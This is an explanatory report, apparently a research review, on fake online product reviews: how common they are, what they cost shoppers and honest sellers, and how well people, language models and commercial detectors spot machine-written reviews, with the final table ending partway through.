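To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual. Fewer than 80 of the products had sellers who started recruiting reviewers shortly before or during the purge, and who therefore got little benefit from the reviews. The researchers compared these products with more than 1,300 whose sellers had started at other times. The purge seemed to target individual reviewers rather than particular products, and the two groups used price cuts, coupons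 and advertising similarly.

Relative to the unlucky products, the others saw their Amazon sales rank number, which is 1 for the best seller, fall by about 31 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 14 to 45). Their sales did not necessarily rise by 31 per cent, because rank and units sold don't move in proportion. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference vanished, as expected.

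The comparison is the best evidence here that fake reviews sell products, but it has two weaknesses. If the purge discouraged recruits from buying, part of the 31 per cent reflects their missing purchases rather than the reviews' effect on other shoppers. The purge also came just as the pandemic was closing shops. The method removes changes in demand that affected all products equally, but a group of fewer than 80 could have contained unusually many products that the pandemic hurt.

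After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell and the average rating of new reviews ended up lower than before the campaign. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 per cent. Among products listed for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings two months after the campaign were one-star. Part of the rise in share came from the loss of paid five-star reviews, but the number of one-star reviews also rose, and their text focused more on poor quality.

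The falling ratings count against the hope that a good new product could use fake reviews to get noticed and then earn honest praise. They fit Mayzlin's 2006 model, in which the weaker product gets more fakes, better than the cases in which Dellarocas found that the better seller fakes more. Some buyers may have given one star to pull an inflated average back down, so the ratings could exaggerate how bad the products were, though even those buyers evidently expected something better.

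Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews on the products that had recruited reviewers, compared with 23 per cent on competing products. Both figures include honest reviews, so they don't measure what share of the fake reviews survived. The median deleted review had been up for 53 days, far longer than the typical recruiting campaign. Despite the deletions, the products that had recruited reviewers kept most of their improved position in search results for at least two months after recruiting ended.

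### What brokers charge

Fake reviews can cost much less than a refund of $20 or more on sites that don't require a purchase. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes an undercover investigation that found brokers selling reviews for as little as £4 and hundreds of businesses buying them. Years earlier, Mayzlin and colleagues had noticed people on Fiverr, a site for small freelance jobs, offering to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5.

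The difference in price between a few pounds and a refunded product fits the idea that having to buy the product is the main barrier to fake reviews on a marketplace. These prices are for posting a review, and because some reviews are later removed, each one that stays up costs more on average.

The refund trade is still going more than six years after the research assistants finished collecting their sample. Osborne (2026) describes specialised websites that coordinate individuals or bots, as well as sellers who recruit through Facebook. Her report also mentions Canadian professional practices that reportedly paid for fake Google reviews, so overseas sellers of cheap gadgets are not the only customers. Honest sellers who see rivals use fake reviews without being punished are tempted to do the same. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving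 fake reviews up, and has made no finding against the company.

Osborne's account shows that the trade in fake reviews persists and has spread across platforms. It doesn't include newer estimates of how a campaign affects sales. The existing estimates are for Amazon in 2019 and 2020, before language models could write reviews cheaply and well.

### How common fake reviews are

The best-known official estimate is that at least 10 per cent of product reviews on third-party e-commerce platforms are likely to be fake. It comes from *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), which Alma Economics produced for Britain's Department for Business and Trade. The consultancy trained a machine learning model to recognise fake reviews and applied it to 2.1 million reviews on nine platforms popular in the UK. It estimated that between 11 and 15 per cent of reviews of consumer electronics, home and kitchen goods,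 and sports and outdoor goods were fake.

The training data came from He and colleagues' Facebook research. This was a sensible choice because earlier models had learned from machine-generated examples or from reviews that platforms had filtered, and either may differ from the fake reviews shoppers see. The model relied mainly on whether products shared reviewers, which better writing doesn't change.

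But the Facebook data identify only the products whose sellers recruited reviewers, not the specific reviews those sellers paid for. Labeling every review of those products as fake would mislabel reviews from honest customers, and labeling every review of other products as genuine would miss fake reviews from sellers who weren't caught. A model trained on such labels may spot suspicious products well but still miscount fake reviews.

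The model also has to work on shops and years other than those it was trained on. It performed well on Amazon reviews that Alma Economics had held back from training, but other platforms have different customers and rules. Small errors matter when most reviews are honest. By the same equation as for Yelp's filter, a model that caught 90 per cent of fakes and had a false positive rate of 2 per cent would label 13 per cent of reviews fake if the true share was 12.5 per cent. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it would label 13 per cent fake if the true share was just under 4 per cent.

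"At least 10 per cent" is therefore too confident, because it treats an estimate that could be too high as a minimum and applies results from three product categories to all products. One in ten is still a reasonable working figure for goods on large marketplaces, and it is much better supported than most other estimates. It does not cover restaurants, hotels, builders or dentists. Meng, Harvey and colleagues repeat the one-in-ten finding in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), but also write that the scale of fraud across online product reviews "remains unknown".

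Another popular claim is that 30 per cent of online reviews are fake. Its origin is unclear, and no study described here supports it. It Works Media (2024), an agency that helps websites rank higher in search results, made a similar claim in a press release, saying that "over a third of reviews are fake". The agency attributes this to a mix of survey data and existing figures, compiled with TruthEngine, a fake review detection site. A detection business benefits from a high number. Survey data also can't establish how many reviews are fake, only what shoppers believe about them.

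Estimates also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Luca and Zervas reported that Yelp had filtered roughly 16 per cent of restaurant reviews. The Boston University story described this as "at least 16 percent" fake, although some of the filtered reviews may have been honest. The Harvard Crimson wrote that Yelp's algorithms found one in five submitted reviews to be fake. Neither figure describes what a diner sees, because Yelp had already moved those reviews off the main page. The 30 per cent claim usually comes with even less detail about the site, the period and the meaning of "fake", so it is of very little use as an estimate.

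Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to any one product. If 12 per cent of reviews in a category are fake, every product could have 12 per cent fake reviews, or one product in five could have 60 per cent and the rest none. The Facebook evidence suggests that fake reviews are spread unevenly, since a campaign could nearly double a product's weekly reviews within days. A shopper comparing five kettles may find that only one has fake reviews, but that kettle may be at the top of the search results.

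## Experiments with shoppers and with paid reviews

Sales data can't show what a particular shopper would have bought without the fake reviews. Experiments get closer to an answer because researchers decide which reviews each shopper sees.

### A mock shop with one bad product

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) report an experiment from February 2020 in which 10,000 British adults shopped on a site resembling Amazon. Each participant picked headphones (£25), dashboard cameras (£50) or cordless vacuum cleaners (£150), then chose one of five products at that price. Which?, the consumer group that funded the study, had already tested the products and labelled one in each category a Best Buy and one a Don't Buy, with the other three in between. Participants didn't see these labels. They earned £2 for taking part, and some won the product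 they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully.

The researchers randomly split participants into six groups. One group saw ratings and reviews that broadly agreed with Which?'s tests. The other five saw fake praise for the worst product.

| What shoppers saw for the worst product | Chose the worst | Chose a middling one | Chose the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings and reviews | 10.5% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
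| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% |
| Inflated stars and fake text | 23.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake text | 21.5% | 54.5% | 24.0% |
| Inflated stars, fake text and a platform endorsement | 24.7% | 50.6% | 24.6% |
| The same, with a warning banner | 18.9% | 57.1% | 23.9% |

Inflating the stars meant raising the worst product's rating from between 2.9 and 3.8, depending on the category, to 4.8. The site sorted products by rating, so this also moved the product up the page. The extra 5.8 percentage points therefore combine the effects of the higher rating and the better position, much as they would on a real marketplace.

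Fake text added another 6.8 points. The researchers lightly edited suspicious reviews from Amazon and left in some typical warning signs, such as gushing language and two reviews by the same person. The clumsy version was far more blatant, with two reviews of a face cream and others whose writers mentioned that the seller had offered them money. It still worked about as well, and the 1.6-point difference was within the range of chance. Participants who saw the clumsy version were 3.8 points less likely than the control group to say they had read the reviews, so some may have noticed only that the reviews were positive.

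To put a value on the bad choices, Akesson and colleagues asked another 1,000 people what they would pay for each product if they knew its features and its Which? score. The survey then drew a price at random. People selected in a lottery got the product at that price if they had offered more, and kept the money if they had offered less. This rule encourages truthful answers, because people who understate what a product is worth to them may miss a bargain, and people who overstate it may overpay. On average, people valued the best headphones at £25.78 and the worst at £6.49, so a shopper misled by fake reviews into choosing the worst pair instead of the best would lose about £19 in value.

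The average loss among everyone who saw inflated stars and fake text was £7.16. The paper describes this as 12 cents for each dollar spent. That figure matches £7.16 as a share of £58.85, the average value of what the control group chose, so it is easier to understand as a 12 per cent loss of value.

That loss is large partly because conditions in the shop favoured fake reviews. Every participant was shown a very poor product with fake praise, had only four alternatives and had to choose one of the products. Only 60 per cent said they had spent as much time as they would when shopping normally. The researchers present the estimate as the loss in this setting, not across the economy.

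Fake reviews had a larger effect on participants who used Amazon more than once a month. These frequent users also finished the task about 30 seconds faster and relied more on ratings and reviews. Participants who said they didn't trust Amazon reviews lost 8 cents per dollar by the paper's measure, compared with 13 cents for those who did.

### What a general warning does

The banner at the top of the search and product pages warned that some reviews might be fake and gave tips from Which? on spotting them, without naming any product. It cut the share of shoppers who chose the worst product by 5.8 percentage points, even though the site was also endorsing that product.

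Nearly all of those shoppers moved to a middling product, and the share choosing the best one hardly changed. This makes sense because a warning gives people a reason to doubt a product with glowing reviews but no information about which of the others is good.

Akesson and colleagues estimate that the banner undid about 44 per cent of the financial harm, but this figure is much less certain than their estimate of how it changed shoppers' choices. The average gain was about £3, with a margin of error of about £3, so the true recovery could be anything from almost nothing to most of the loss.

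The experiment also kept the fake reviews the same whether or not shoppers saw a warning. Outside the experiment, fakers could adapt to warier readers, as they do in Knapp's model. A warning on every page might make shoppers doubt honest reviews too, a harm the mock-shop experiment could not fully measure.

### Being misled and distrusting honest reviews

Gandhi and colleagues tried to separate these two harms using Amazon data. They needed to know how suspicious shoppers already were, so they showed 401 people ten product pages each, asked how likely it was that each seller had bought fake reviews, and paid more for more accurate guesses. On average, people put the probability at 42 per cent for products whose sellers had bought reviews and 39 per cent for those whose sellers hadn't.

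Reading the reviews didn't help. In a follow-up, 100 other people could open a sample of ten reviews for each product and did so 86 per cent of the time. Those who looked gave average answers of 35.2 per cent for the guilty products and 34.8 per cent for the honest ones.

The researchers then built these beliefs into a model of demand. In the model, a shopper weighs a product's price and search position against the quality she expects, which she infers from its star rating and number of reviews. The more common she thinks fakes are, the less quality she infers from a high rating. After fitting the model to weekly Amazon data, the researchers removed the reviews they estimated to be fake, which lowered the average rating of products whose sellers had bought reviews by 0.7 stars. They also let sellers change their prices in response.

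Fake reviews mostly hurt shoppers who buy a different product because of them. Suppose one shopper buys a kettle because of its fake reviews, while a second would have bought it anyway. The first ends up with a worse kettle than she would otherwise have chosen. The second may be disappointed, but she loses money only if the seller has used the inflated rating to raise the price.

If shoppers doubt every rating, some pass over a kettle that deserved its 4.7 stars, but sellers also compete more on price, which benefits those who still buy it.

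The percentages below come from the dollar totals in the 2024 draft, which account for sellers adjusting their prices. Each row is a comparison with a market with no fake reviews and no distrust.

| Market | Benefit to shoppers | Profits of honest sellers | Profits of sellers who bought reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, but shoppers trust ratings | −0.79% | −3.2% | +30.2% |
| No fake reviews, but shoppers distrust ratings | +0.15% | −1.7% | −3.5% |
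| Fake reviews and distrust | −0.68% | −4.9% | +27.7% |

Nearly all the harm to shoppers comes from being misled. Distrust alone costs them 0.04 per cent if prices stay fixed, and lower prices turn that loss into a gain too small to depend on. In the 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues write more cautiously that price competition "largely" offsets the harm from distrust. The 2024 draft gives inconsistent figures for the average total harm, $0.24 in its introduction and $0.15 in its results.

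Honest sellers lose some customers to sellers with fake reviews, and their remaining customers are less willing to pay for a good rating. The price cuts that compensate shoppers for distrust come out of honest sellers' profits. The model doesn't cover what happens if those sellers respond by spending less on quality, so distrust could harm shoppers more in the long run than the table suggests.

In the same dollar totals, Amazon earns about 1 per cent less with both fake reviews and distrust than with neither. This fits the 2025 conclusion about the platform better than the 2024 one.

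Much of the difference between the loss of less than 1 per cent in the Amazon model and the 12 per cent loss in the mock shop comes from how many people switched products. Fake praise moved 12.6 per cent of participants in the mock shop to the worst product. In the Amazon model, products with fake reviews rose from 12.9 to 16.2 per cent of units sold, an increase of 3.3 points, and those products weren't always the worst available. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a shopper meets a bad product with convincing fake reviews. The model is a better guide to the average loss over many purchases, most of which are of products without fake reviews.

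### When payment improves reviews and when it biases them

Most buyers never write a review, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. Paying for reviews could therefore make ratings more representative, as long as the payment doesn't change what people say.

Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, ran an experiment on eBay in which they offered some buyers a rebate for leaving feedback. The rebate slightly raised the share of buyers who left any. Buyers offered a rebate were also more likely to leave positive feedback after fast shipping and less likely to leave negative feedback after slow shipping. The paper concludes that feedback bought this way is biased.

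In the published version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (2015), larger rebates barely increased the chance that buyers left feedback and had no effect on how quickly they left it or how much they bid. If buyers had treated the rebate as payment for their time, larger rebates should have produced more feedback. The results look more like gratitude, with buyers being lenient toward a seller who had been generous to them.

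The eBay rebate rewarded buyers for any feedback, positive or negative, but they still left kinder feedback. Rules that forbid only payment for praise would not prevent this. Telling readers about the payment would let them allow for the bias, but it wouldn't reveal the complaints that buyers decided not to post.

Evidence from Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, is more favourable. Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020) studied a system in which sellers could choose to reward buyers for feedback. As Gandhi and colleagues summarise the study, higher-quality sellers tended to join, which made the market more efficient. Offering a reward can itself signal quality, because a seller with a good product gains when more buyers describe it, while a seller with a bad one would be paying for complaints.

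The two results are compatible. On eBay the researchers controlled who received a rebate, so the offer carried no information about the item's quality, and the experiment isolated the effect on what buyers wrote. On Taobao sellers chose whether to offer a reward, so the offer was a signal of quality. Gratitude could have softened some of the feedback there too without cancelling the benefit. But the signal depends on buyers being free to complain. If a seller can withhold the reward from anyone who gives fewer than five stars, as in the Facebook refund trade, offering one suits bad sellers as well as good ones.

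The effect of paying for reviews also depends on who pays. Fradkin and Holtz (2023) studied an experiment in which Airbnb itself offered guests a coupon for reviewing their stay. The extra reviews were more negative on average than the ones guests wrote unprompted. A guest who gets a coupon from Airbnb has no particular reason to be kind to the host, and the coupon draws reviews from guests with lukewarm opinions who wouldn't otherwise have written one.

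Paying for reviews is therefore most useful when the platform pays the same amount for praise and complaints. Payment from the seller can still help if the seller can't make it depend on the rating, though the reviews will probably be somewhat generous. If the seller pays only for five-star reviews, readers can learn little about the product from them.

### When a business gets caught

Sellers who buy praise also risk exposure. Yelp places a "Consumer Alert" on the page of a business that it suspects of manipulating reviews, usually for about 90 days. Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, studied how getting caught this way affects a business. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that, in the study, businesses using fake praise could damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust.

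The headline is broader than the study's design supports. A study of alerts measures the harm from being publicly caught, which a business avoids if its fake reviews go unnoticed. Determining whether fakes hurt businesses more than they help would also require knowing how many businesses escape detection and how much they earn. In the Amazon model, the gain for sellers who bought reviews is more than a quarter of their profits.

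Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, studied the same alerts more fully, using about 750,000 reviews of the 4,963 businesses that received one between 2012 and 2023. They compared how each business's ratings changed around the time of its alert with ratings at about 150,000 other businesses in a dataset Yelp provides for research.

Ratings of the alerted businesses fell immediately. This may be partly because customers punished the business and partly because a campaign ended, since new ratings will drop when the paid five-star reviews stop arriving. Either way, the business loses its advantage. But fewer than 5,000 alerts in nearly eleven years is a modest threat, and a business that thinks it will probably escape may take the risk.

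Chains were more common among the alerted businesses (10.4 per cent) than in the comparison group (7.4 per cent), whereas the earlier hotel and restaurant studies had found less manipulation by chains. Watson and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the wider range of industries on Yelp. Car dealers, movers and burger restaurants were the most common types of business to receive alerts.

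In the researchers' experiments, participants who saw an alert thought better of Yelp's integrity, even though alerts could remind people that the site contains fakes. People who reviewed a business with an alert also later wrote higher-quality reviews of other businesses. Watson and colleagues recommend alerts over Amazon's practice of silently removing fake reviews.

Unlike the banner in the mock shop, an alert tells shoppers which business to doubt, so it should do less damage to honest ones.

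### Would machine-written fakes change the results?

The Amazon model uses star ratings and review counts but not wording, so a five-star review has the same effect in it whether a person or a language model wrote the text. The same is true of the inflated stars in the mock shop. Language models would change these estimates only by changing how many fakes sellers post or how many stay up. If either number rose, shoppers would be misled more often and would probably trust ratings less, but data from 2019 and 2020 can't show by how much.

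The 6.8 points that fake text added in the mock shop are more sensitive to whether a person or a language model wrote it. Akesson and colleagues deliberately used reviews with visible warning signs, which a language model can easily leave out. Better-written fakes would mislead more people if some participants noticed the signs and discounted the praise, but would make little difference if most participants hardly read the text. The success of the face cream reviews suggests that most hardly read it, but no group saw well-written fakes, so the experiment can't settle the question. The 6.8 points are more likely to understate the effect of machine-written fakes than to overstate it.

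Fluent fake reviews can also make warnings less effective. The banner told shoppers to "Inspect the comments (don't rely on star ratings alone)", which is poor advice if the comments are fluent and false. But participants who saw it were also 4 points more likely to choose by brand, which doesn't require recognising a fake. Choosing by brand favours established brands over honest newcomers, who depend most on reviews. Yelp's alerts should be less vulnerable, because Yelp issues them for things like payment offers and clusters of reviews from one internet address.

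Gratitude towards a seller should soften a buyer's opinion whether she writes an incentivised review herself or has a language model word it. Language models pose a greater risk in schemes that pay for long or detailed feedback, because a buyer can now turn "works fine" into three paragraphs about battery life and build quality even if she noticed neither.

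## Laboratory tests: can people and software recognise machine-written reviews?

Other researchers have tested whether people and software can pick out fake reviews, a task the shoppers in the mock shop were not given. They first used fakes written by people and later used reviews written by language models.

### Research before ChatGPT

To test whether anyone can spot fake reviews, researchers need reviews they know to be fake. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, a dollar each to write a fake hotel review. The writers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a favourable review written as if by a guest. The researchers mixed these reviews with 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago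 hotels.

Three students judged 160 of the reviews and got between 53 and 62 per cent right, when guessing would have given 50. They mostly believed the reviews, and one student called fewer than 12 per cent fake, although half were. A program that compared the frequencies of words and word pairs got 89.8 per cent right on hotels that were not in its training data. Real guests wrote more about bathrooms, floors and locations, while the paid writers wrote more about husbands, business trips and holidays, and used "I" more often. Ott and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to invent the layout of a place they have never seen. This is less of a problem with a language model, which can take the layout from the hotel's website or from earlier reviews.

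The method worked much less well on a real site. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, used it to separate Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels that the site's software had filtered out from those it had left up. Accuracy fell to about 68 per cent. Measures of reviewers' behaviour gave 86 per cent, but that figure is hard to interpret because the labels came from Yelp's own filter. If the filter uses behaviour, as Mukherjee and colleagues suspect, any program based on behaviour will tend to reproduce its labels, even where they are wrong.

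The drop to 68 per cent is more informative. The reviews Yelp filtered out used much the same words as the rest, whereas the wording of the Mechanical Turk reviews had stood out. Either people who post fake reviews on real sites write more convincingly than people paid a dollar per review, or Yelp had filtered out many honest reviews.

In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, to write Yelp-style reviews that the statistical detectors of the time could not tell from real ones. Software can also spread its posts over time, which avoids the sudden burst of reviews that exposes a team of hired writers. Yao and colleagues also built a detector for their generated reviews, which exploits the fact that a network loses some of the statistical detail of its examples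 in training. Text detectors still depend on generated text differing from human writing in ways that a reader may not notice.

### Readers

Meng and colleagues tested readers on 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. They drew 25 at random from a collection of Amazon reviews and had OpenAI's o1 model write the other 25 from details of real products. They had first measured ordinary reviews, which averaged about 30 words. More than half contained a misspelling, and one in ten had words in capitals for emphasis. They told o1 to include the same sort of untidiness.

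They recruited a sample of 300 British adults matched to the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and excluded 12 with incomplete data. Each participant saw all 50 reviews alongside the product information and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one.

On average, participants classified 50.8 per cent of the reviews correctly. They judged 65.8 per cent of the real reviews to be real, but also 64.2 per cent of the machine-written ones, so their judgement that a review was real was almost no evidence that a person had written it. No participants seemed to be especially good at the task. Scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, compared with about 7 if everyone had flipped a coin 50 times. Younger participants did slightly better, but familiarity with language models made no difference. Confidence averaged 67 per cent and was unrelated to accuracy.

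Participants tended to distrust praise. The higher a review's star rating, the more often they called it fake, which Meng and colleagues call a "scepticism bias". This made them better at identifying machine-written reviews but worse at recognising real ones. The habit is reasonable on a real marketplace, where sellers mostly pay for five-star reviews. It failed in this test partly because o1's reviews had a lower average rating (3.9 stars) than the real ones (4.4). It also leaves readers vulnerable to fake complaints about a seller's rival and to four-star fakes that include a minor complaint.

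These results rest on only 25 machine-written reviews, from one model and one set of instructions. With nearly 300 participants, the average for those 25 is precise, but another 25 might have been easier or harder to spot. Some of the 25 supposedly real reviews may also have been fake. If one Amazon review in ten is fake, we would expect two or three fakes among them, and participants who sensed something wrong with those would have lost marks.

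An earlier study, Kovács's *The Turing test of online reviews* (2024), used more reviews and had similar results. Kovács had GPT-4 write restaurant reviews and paid participants extra for accuracy. People in a pilot had recognised human writing by its typos and capitals, so he asked GPT-4 to include those too. The two experiments had 301 participants in total, and the first used 100 machine-written reviews and 100 real ones from 2019, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars*. Participants in the first experiment were right about half the time, and they mistook machine-written reviews for human ones more often than the reverse. They were even more confident that the machine-written reviews were authentic, according to an account from the Association of American Universities.

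Machine-written text may be easier to recognise in other kinds of writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) cites research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing were good at recognising machine-written text. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Kovács found that experience with AI helped with reviews, perhaps because a review gives the reader so few clues.

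### Language models as judges

Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models and asked each model about each review three times.

| Judge | Real reviews recognised | Machine-written reviews recognised |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 6.7% |
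| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |
| Human participants | 65.8% | 35.8% |

Six of the seven models classified nearly every review as real, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than chance on both real and machine-written reviews. o1 had generated the 25 machine-written reviews, but in 75 attempts it correctly identified a review as machine-written only once. Overall, the models caught about 9 per cent of the machine-written reviews, and their average confidence was 86 per cent.

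Review length affected the models' judgements more than the human participants'. The models were more likely to classify a long review as real, whether a person or a machine had written it, so a faker could have avoided detection more often just by prompting the text generator for more detail.

A judge that labels every review human-written can still have high accuracy on a real site if few of the reviews are machine-written. If 3 per cent were, Grok-3 would be 97 per cent accurate without catching any of them.

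These were leading models in early 2025. Much stronger ones now exist, and they may be better at both judging and writing reviews, so a repeat of the test could show higher or lower accuracy. In any case, asking a general-purpose model to judge reviews is a weak method of detection. The alternative is to train a detector on many reviews of known origin.

### Detectors trained on reviews

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, summarised Google Maps reviews from before 2018 and had six language models write nearly 79,000 reviews from the summaries, in a wide range of tones. For some, they had the model add spelling mistakes or used software to swap words. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, to separate these reviews from human ones. On reviews held back from training, it had an F1 score of 99.98 per cent.

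F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of machine-written reviews that the detector catches:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

If a detector catches 90 of 100 machine-written reviews and also flags 30 human-written ones, its recall is 90 per cent, its precision is 75 per cent and its F1 is about 82 per cent. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Researchers often calculate F1 separately for machine-written and human-written texts, then average the two. Grok-3, which labelled every text real, scores 0 per cent on the machine-written texts and 67 per cent on the human-written ones, an average of 33 per cent. A detector can therefore get an averaged F1 of about a third by giving the same answer every time.

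When Schäfer and colleagues tried their detector on RAID, a public collection of human- and machine-written texts, the detector's F1 score fell to 41 per cent on film reviews, 36 on news and 30 on Reddit posts. Detectors trained on other material also failed on Google reviews, and one trained on RAID's news articles labelled every Google review machine-written.

The detector did worse on new subject matter than on reviews from new language models. Its F1 score was above 99 per cent on reviews by Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4, none of which had written any of the training data. This held for reviews of health apps and for reviews of only 20 to 100 words. But Schäfer and colleagues used the same 50 instruction templates as before, so the detector may, as they acknowledge, have learned the marks of those templates rather than of machine writing in general.

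A broker can ask for a different style of review. In an earlier study summarised by Schäfer and colleagues, Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub found that ChatGPT's restaurant reviews were formal, polite and impersonal unless the user asked for another style. A detector that relied on formality would fail once brokers asked for slang. The machine-written reviews in Schäfer and colleagues' study also had on average about 42 more distinct words and 21 more punctuation marks than the human ones. Some of that gap could come from length alone, and asking for a short, plain review might remove much of it.

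Detectors do better when they are trained on a broader range of text. One trained on the Google reviews and all three parts of RAID had an F1 above 95 per cent on each. A platform could train a detector on its own reviews. It has plenty of human-written examples from before ChatGPT, but it would have to keep generating new machine-written ones, because it can't be sure which of its recent reviews a machine wrote.

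### Why short reviews are hard

A 30-word review is about 40 tokens long. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) works out how such a short length affects detectors that score each token and average the scores. One such method measures how predictable each token is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

Scores for single tokens vary a lot, and the average settles down only as the text gets longer. Its spread shrinks with the square root of the length, so it is more than twice as wide at 40 tokens as at 200. Suppose an operator picks a cut-off that only 1 per cent of long human texts exceed. More of the short ones will exceed it by luck:

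**False positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))**

Here n₀ is the length at which the operator set the cut-off, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 2.33 for a 1 per cent false positive rate. A cut-off set at 200 tokens gives a false positive rate of 12 per cent at 50 tokens and 18 per cent at 30.

The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length. That was true of Binoculars, a method that compares the predictions of two language models. A cut-off that should have given 5 per cent false positives gave 22 per cent at 30 tokens. Two simpler methods gave short human texts lower scores than long ones, so false positives fell to 2 per cent, but the methods also missed more machine-written text.

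Setting a separate cut-off for each length keeps the false positive rate constant, but a short text still gives a detector little evidence. Janga and Zhan held false positives at 5 per cent and tested all three methods on a mixture of Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. The methods caught between 7 and 16 per cent of machine-written passages at 30 tokens, and between 9 and 22 per cent at 50. Flagging passages at random would have caught 5 per cent. The best method caught 59 per cent at 200 tokens. They estimate that one of the simpler methods would need about 1,100 tokens, or more than 800 words, to catch 80 per cent, and few product reviews are that long. They propose that a detector should give no verdict when a text is too short for it.

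### Commercial detectors

The methods that Janga and Zhan tested need no training on labelled examples. Commercial detectors, which companies train on private collections of text, do much better. Jabarian and Imas tested several of these detectors on human texts from before 2020 and on matching texts by four language models. The table gives their results for reviews of fewer than 50 words. It shows the share of machine-written reviews that each detector missed as a range because the share depends on which model wrote the text.

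| Reviews under 50 words | Pangram: false positives | Pangram: missed | GPTZero: false positives | GPTZero: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.9% | 0–1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% |
| Restaurants | 2.5% | 0–6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7–20.0% |

Pangram's results are remarkable for texts this short, and they are evidence that software can recognise machine-written reviews. But the test was small and fairly easy. It included only about 67 human-written Amazon reviews of this length, so one more mistake would have raised the false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points. The language models were given only a brief request to sound human, without the detailed instructions on typos and slang that Meng and colleagues used. One of the short machine-written passages printed in the paper is a model's refusal to write a joke, which a broker would not post as a review.

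A detector's accuracy also depends on its cut-off, the score above which it flags a review as machine-written. In their main comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best cut-off using the same texts they tested it on. For Amazon reviews, Pangram's best cut-off was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A platform that flagged only reviews scoring above 0.5 would have missed more machine-written ones.

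Sellers can also buy software that rewrites text to get past detectors. After one such tool, StealthGPT, rewrote the machine-written Amazon reviews of all lengths, Pangram missed 2.5 to 5 per cent of them, Originality.ai 4 to 9 per cent and GPTZero 64 to 68 per cent.

Some detectors don't accept text as short as a typical review. Originality.ai rejected some of Jabarian and Imas's short passages as too short. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) lists minimum lengths of 80 words for QuillBot, 350 characters for Copyleaks and 250 characters for GPTZero. A 30-word review has roughly 165 characters. GPTZero did return scores for Jabarian and Imas's short passages, so its minimum may not apply to every way of using it.

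Detection companies advertise much higher accuracy than the results for short reviews support. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98 per cent for Pangram and 99.76 per cent for GPTZero, among others, and notes that they come from marketing or the vendors' own tests. Outside tests on longer texts can produce similarly high figures. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both detectors correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by recent language models. However, none of these texts were product reviews. Also, a detector with a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of classifying all 200 human texts correctly.

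The two detectors agree less often about published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated. The detectors disagreed on 118. This may be partly because published articles can mix human and machine writing, which clean test sets leave out.

AI-assisted reviews raise the same difficulty. Some detectors have a "mixed" label for such texts, but it is less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on college application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low for the "AI" label and about ten times higher when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted as AI use.

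Checking a review costs more than generating it. At the prices Jabarian and Imas recorded, Pangram charged about $0.0016 to check a short Amazon review. GPT-4o mini's output for a 33-word review cost $0.000026 in 2024, roughly a sixtieth as much. Checking a million reviews would still cost only about $1,600, so a large platform would probably worry more about detection errors than about the cost.

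### How many flags would be right

Laboratory tests, unlike real sites, usually contain about as many machine-written texts as human ones. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) puts the machine-written share at 3 per cent, a figure from the detector company Pangram. At that share, a site with a million reviews would have 30,000 machine-written reviews and 970,000 human-written ones. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the machine-written reviews would flag 27,000 of them. The table gives its precision at three false positive rates.

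| False positive rate | Human-written reviews flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 970 | 97% |
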